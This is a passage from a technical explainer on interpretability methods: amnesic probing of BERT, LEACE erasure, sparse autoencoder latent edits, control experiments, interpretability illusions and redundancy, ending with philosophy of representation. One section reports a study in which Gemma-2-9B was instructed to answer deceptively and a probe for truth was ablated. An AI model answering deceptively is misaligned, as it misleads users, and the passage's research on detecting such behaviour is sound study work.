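In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model that learned by filling in hidden words. The probes predicted whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. The researchers then removed this information from the activations and passed the result to the step that predicts words. BERT got 94.0% of words right before the removal and 94.2% after it, so word prediction at this layer didn't depend on the information the probes had found.

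BERT's accuracy was so high in that test because it could see the words it had to predict. When the words were hidden, as in BERT's training, removing the same information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. Whether claim 4 holds therefore depends on the task as well as the inputs.

### Removing a concept from the activations

Amnesic probing, the method behind this result, works in rounds. A researcher trains a linear probe for the property, whose direction *w* has length 1, and replaces each activation *h* with h − (w·h)w, which erases the activation's component along *w*. The researcher repeats this with a new probe trained on what is left, until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.

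Erasing hundreds of directions could harm a model whatever they encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore also erased the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal:

| Property | Directions erased | Accuracy after removal | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
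| Basic part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The evidence that BERT uses basic parts of speech looks good, because erasing random directions hurt performance much less. The evidence for grammatical relations is weak, because BERT's activations have only 768 entries, and erasing any 738 directions leaves very little. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property hurt performance, though six is a small sample.

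Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, removing random directions now did more harm than removing the targeted ones. They then tried LEACE, a method that removes linearly readable information with far fewer directions. Removing grammatical relations took 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 86.8%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 93.7%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points instead of 85.

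Erasing a probe's direction can also damage other properties that correlate with the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can put weight on these properties even when the concept's own coordinates would separate the classes perfectly.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes a person's profession (positive for surgeons, negative for teachers), the second encodes gender, and the later layers use only the first. Profession and gender are correlated in the training data, so the gender probe learns the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8). Erasing it changes two surgeons as follows:

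- (1, 2) becomes (−0.32, 0.24)
- (1, −2) becomes (1.6, −1.2)

The model now classifies the first surgeon as a teacher. A researcher who saw accuracy fall after the "removal of gender" would wrongly conclude that the model had used gender.

Elazar and colleagues used a second control, in which they give the model the true labels of the removed property and retrain its last step. If accuracy recovers, they take this as evidence that the missing property accounts for the damage. This control would also fail on the two surgeons. Given each person's gender, the retrained step can predict the profession from the damaged activation, so accuracy would recover.

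These criticisms don't undermine the result about phrases, because removing too much information would lower accuracy, and accuracy didn't fall when information about phrase boundaries was removed. The remaining doubt is whether the word-prediction step could use some trace of phrase boundaries that linear probes can't detect.

### Changing one latent

An SAE allows a much smaller edit. For the spam latent, the procedure would be:

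1. Choose an output to measure and write down the expected change. If the prompt asks whether a message is spam, the output could be the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", and removing the latent should lower it.
2. Run the model on a message, and record the activation *h* and the code *z*.
3. Copy the code and change one entry, for example by setting the spam latent to zero. Call the new code *z′*.
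4. Decode only the difference and add it to the original activation: h′ = h + D(z′ − z).
5. Let the later layers continue from *h′* and record the output.
6. Repeat this on many messages, with and without spam, and compare the average change with the expected one.

Lamsiyah and colleagues call step 4 an error-preserving edit because it keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The alternative, passing the edited reconstruction Dz′ to the later layers, discards that part.

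The French text about dogs from the first section shows the difference. Its activation is (1.4, 0.8), its code is (1.4, 0, 0) and its reconstruction is (1.4, 0). Suppose the later layers compute an output score by adding the two coordinates, and the edit sets the French latent to zero:

| What the later layers receive | Activation | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (1.4, 0.8) | 2.2 | none |
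| Error-preserving edit | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| Reconstruction without any edit | (1.4, 0) | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Reconstruction with the edit | (0, 0) | 0 | −2.2 |

The French latent accounts for a −1.4 change in the score. Swapping in the edited reconstruction changes the score by −2.2 because it also discards the dog information in the reconstruction error. Subtracting the effect of the unedited reconstruction gives the correct −1.4 here, but only because the score is a simple sum. In a real model, the effects of editing the latent and discarding the error can interact.

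The SAE's reconstruction error can easily be larger than the edit. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, the reconstructions had an average cosine of 0.89 with the original activations and a normalised squared error of 0.21, so the error was about 46% as long as the activation (√0.21 ≈ 0.46). The study's main edit removed only 5.7% of the activation's length. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction would have moved it about eight times as far as the edit did.

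### Controls for an edit

The easiest control is to run the edit with the latents unchanged (z′ = z). The formula then returns *h* exactly, so any change in the output means that the code has a bug or discards the reconstruction error.

The next control is to make an edit of the same size along other latents. Any large enough push can change a model's answer, and removing a latent that helps rebuild a dominant direction can do damage unrelated to the concept. The comparison latents have to be active on the same texts. *Decodability is Not Causality* removed 16 random latents out of 16,384, which flipped about 1% of the model's answers. But the removal also left the model's output probabilities almost unchanged, presumably because most of those latents were already at zero. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* deals with this by choosing comparison latents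 that fire about as often as the one under test.

Replacement values should also be realistic. Zero is an ordinary value for a latent that rarely fires. For a latent that fires on most texts, its average value or its value on a comparable text is better. Setting a latent far above its usual maximum may produce an activation unlike any the later layers have processed, and their response would reveal little about how they normally behave.

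The last control is to measure outputs that should not change. The editing scores in the previous section come from RAVEL, a test of this kind. In Karvonen and colleagues' example, it copies selected latent values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris", and the model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. A good score doesn't validate the dictionary, though, since one of Korznikov and colleagues' partly frozen SAEs scored as well as the trained one. After editing a spam latent, the researcher could check that the model still correctly identifies each message's language and sender.

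An ablation tests claim 4 only if the researcher measures the model's own output. Two other SAEBench tests set latents to zero and then measure a probe's accuracy without running the later layers. These tests measure how cleanly the dictionary separates concepts, but not what the model uses. The choice of output also matters, because a latent that affects the estimated direction of a neutrino may have no effect on another estimate. The neutrino study therefore calls a latent causal only with respect to one output.

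### Whether probes and interventions agree

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the same latents both ways. They generated sentences with known labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They then compared several SAE designs on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

The latents looked specific when judged by prediction, since most were informative about only one concept. But each concept was spread over many latents, and sparse probes generally needed about ten of them to reach their best score. For each concept, Mueller and colleagues then took the most correlated latent, set it to five times its maximum value, kept the reconstruction error in place, and measured all four concepts at the model's last layer.

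The two tests gave matching results for the target concept, which became stronger as expected, but not for specificity, because the edits also changed many unrelated concepts. The study defines selectivity as the effect on the target divided by the summed effects on the values of the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across designs and models. The side effects are smaller than these ratios suggest, because the sum covers seven to nine values, such as "past tense" and "science". Still, at a selectivity of 0.29, a typical unrelated value moves about 40% as much as the target.

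The very large replacement value might explain some of the spread. The study also measured effects with probes on the last layer rather than in the model's output text, so an apparent side effect might not show up in that text. Mueller and colleagues did rule out interactions between latents as the source of the side effects, because editing two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

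*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* reports a more favourable result for one narrow task in GPT-2 Small, completing sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with the right name. Newer SAE designs were competitive with directions computed from labels in separating the relevant concepts and controlling the model's answer.

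*Decodability is Not Causality* started from a probe on raw activations. It instructed the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively whether factual statements were true. A linear probe at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. Erasing its direction flipped 18% of the model's answers, so in this case the direction does matter to the output. The study then removed different sets of 16 latents:

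| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both of the next two rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Directions best aligned with the probe's | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest effect on the output per unit of change | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The latents best aligned with the probe are a poor guide to what the model uses. Removing them shortened the activation by 13.9%, more than twice as much as removing the second set did, but flipped half as many answers. Alignment ignores how strongly a latent fires. The first set was chosen with firing strength taken into account, and removing it flipped nearly three times as many answers as removing the third. A probe can therefore help find latents that the model uses, provided they are ranked by their actual contributions to the probe's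 score.

Removing the latents made the model less inclined to answer "True", whether or not the statement was true, so the flips don't show that the model had used these latents to decide how to lie. In a test on 800 statements with the second set, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. The model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so there were far more of those answers to change. Even so, 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the "False" answers, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

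Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why a probe's score cannot determine the effect of an edit. In the toy model, plain French texts have activation (2, 0), and texts with none of the concepts have (0, 0). If one set of later layers outputs the first coordinate, and another outputs the first coordinate plus five times the second, both give the same outputs on these texts, so every correlation and every probe is identical. But adding the dog direction, (−0.6, 0.8), changes the first set's output by −0.6 and the second set's by +3.4. Even the sign of the effect depends on how the later layers use the second coordinate, which is zero in all of these texts.

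The model's gradient does contain this information. It gives the rate at which the output *F* changes with each entry of the activation, and one backward pass through the network computes it. For removing latent *i*, with value zᵢ and dictionary direction dᵢ, the predicted change is

−zᵢ (dᵢ · ∇F)

For the French latent in the earlier example, this is −1.4 × 1 = −1.4, which is exact because the score is linear. In real models it is an approximation. Guo and colleagues tested it on four combinations of model and SAE. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases, and a linear probe did so in 17–35%. The probe may have scored below 50% partly because it read only the last token. When a latent fires only on earlier tokens, the probe predicts no change, which is always wrong for a removal that had an effect.

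These results are consistent with the table, where the latents with the largest gradients flipped only 5.4% of answers, because that ranking left out zᵢ. Removing a latent that hardly fires has little effect, however sensitive the model is to it. The formula with zᵢ is good for shortlisting latents, but the researcher should then test them with real edits.

### Edits that work through an unused route

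An edit can pass all these tests without revealing how the model normally produces its answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this happens, and Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand.

Text A has the activation (2, 0, 1) and text B has (0, 0, 0). The later layers output the sum of the second and third coordinates, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. The first coordinate differs between the texts, but the later layers ignore it. The second could change the output but is zero on both texts, so it is dormant. The model normally uses the third coordinate.

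Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and give B the same component along *v* as A. The difference between the activations has a component of √2 along *v*, so the edit adds √2 × *v* = (1, 1, 0). The table compares this with other edits:

| What B receives from A | B's new activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third coordinate | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Component along *v* | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
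| First coordinate | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Editing along *v* changes B's output to A's, just as editing the normal route does. But the edit leaves the third coordinate, which normally produces the output, unchanged. It takes a difference from a coordinate that the model ignores and writes part of it into one that is normally inactive. A latent that reads the sum of the first two coordinates would also separate the texts perfectly, so it would pass the probe as well as the intervention.

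The last two rows show how to detect this. Neither half of *v* has any effect when copied alone.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the name-completion task. They searched one component of GPT-2 Small for a direction that controls which name the model prefers. Copying the component along that direction from a sentence with the names in the opposite order reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. Copying the component's entire activation did not reduce it at all. That would be very odd if the direction were part of the normal route, but it makes sense if the dormant part has nearly the same value in both sentences. When they first took out the part of the direction that later layers ignore, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the main stream of activations that runs between layers behaved differently, with reductions of 141% before the same step and 128%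 after it. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

They had searched for a direction that changes the output, and such a search favours illusions like this. SAE training doesn't select directions that way, and a dictionary direction that pointed partly along a coordinate that is always zero would make reconstructions worse. SAE latents should therefore be less prone to these illusions, although training doesn't rule them out. Very large edits could still activate dormant parts of the network in other ways.

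### Concepts that survive removal

Removing a concept from one place in a model may change nothing even if the model uses the concept, because the model may also store it elsewhere. Suppose a model stores "the user writes French" in two places, each with a value of 1, and replies in French if the sum is above 0.5. Removing either copy leaves a sum of 1, so the model still replies in French. Testing each copy separately would therefore seem to show that the model uses neither. Removing both brings the sum to 0 and changes the language of the reply.

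The second copy may not be active beforehand. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components in language models, which do little until another component stops working and then take over its role. SAEs add another kind of redundancy because they often split a concept among several latents. In Mueller and colleagues' data, probes needed about ten latents per concept, so removing the best one would leave most of the concept in place.

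A researcher can look for hidden copies of the concept by removing all the latents that detect it, along with the raw-activation probe's direction, at several layers at once. This edit is larger, so the controls for size and side effects matter more. Measuring logits instead of final answers also helps. If the logit for a French reply depends on the sum of two equal copies, removing one halves the logit even though the reply stays the same. The researcher can also activate the latent on texts that lack the concept. If an English message then gets a French reply, the latent can influence the output, though it may not normally do so.

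Redundancy is less of a worry for the phrase-boundary information in BERT because it was removed just before the word-prediction step, so no later layer could bring in another copy.

### What else representation might require

Suppose a latent detects a concept, the right edits to it change the output as expected, and the effect runs through the pathway the model normally uses. Whether this is enough for the model to represent the concept is partly a philosophical question.

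Chalmers considers finding the concepts active in a system only the first step. If latents for "kill" and "humans" both fire, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A latent for negation wouldn't settle it, because "kill the weeds, not the flowers" and "kill the flowers, not the weeds" involve the same concepts. To understand the system, one has to know the proposition, meaning the complete thought that can be true or false, and the system's attitude to it. A latent for war might fire both in a system that believes a war has started and in one that has starting a war as its goal.

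Interventions could provide some evidence about attitudes. If raising a "war" latent makes a model answer questions as though a war had begun, and plan evacuations, the latent behaves like part of a belief. If the model instead starts choosing actions that would lead to war, the latent behaves more like part of a goal. A change in a single logit can't distinguish the two, so an experiment would have to cover many kinds of behaviour.

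One objection is that belief and desire are crude everyday categories, as the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued, and a language model may have no states that fit them. Chalmers accepts that the categories may need refining and proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", which need not be sentence-like or belong to a mind. Even a thermostat plausibly has them on this view, since it registers the current temperature and works to reach a set one. This answers the objection that the categories are too human, but it sets a very low bar for having such attitudes. It's also hard to say which experiment would show that a latent belongs to one of the new categories until someone defines them precisely.

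Yetman's four conditions, from the first section, are easier to test. Probes provide evidence about the first two (information that the system can exploit), tests of the model's behaviour on varied inputs about the third (robust behaviour), and controlled edits about the fourth (a causal role).

Several descriptions of what a state represents can meet all four conditions at once. For example, a latent might fire on nearly all spam and on some newsletters that people signed up for, and edits might confirm its role in the model's answers. It could represent spam and be wrong about the newsletters, or it could represent bulk mail, in which case firing on them is correct. Its values and the effects of every edit are the same either way. The third condition helps somewhat, because the better description depends on which behaviour the latent supports. If the model uses it to warn people about fraud,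 "spam" is the better description, and the newsletters are mistakes. If the model uses it to sort mail into folders, "bulk mail" fits at least as well. If the model does both, the four conditions don't determine which description is right.
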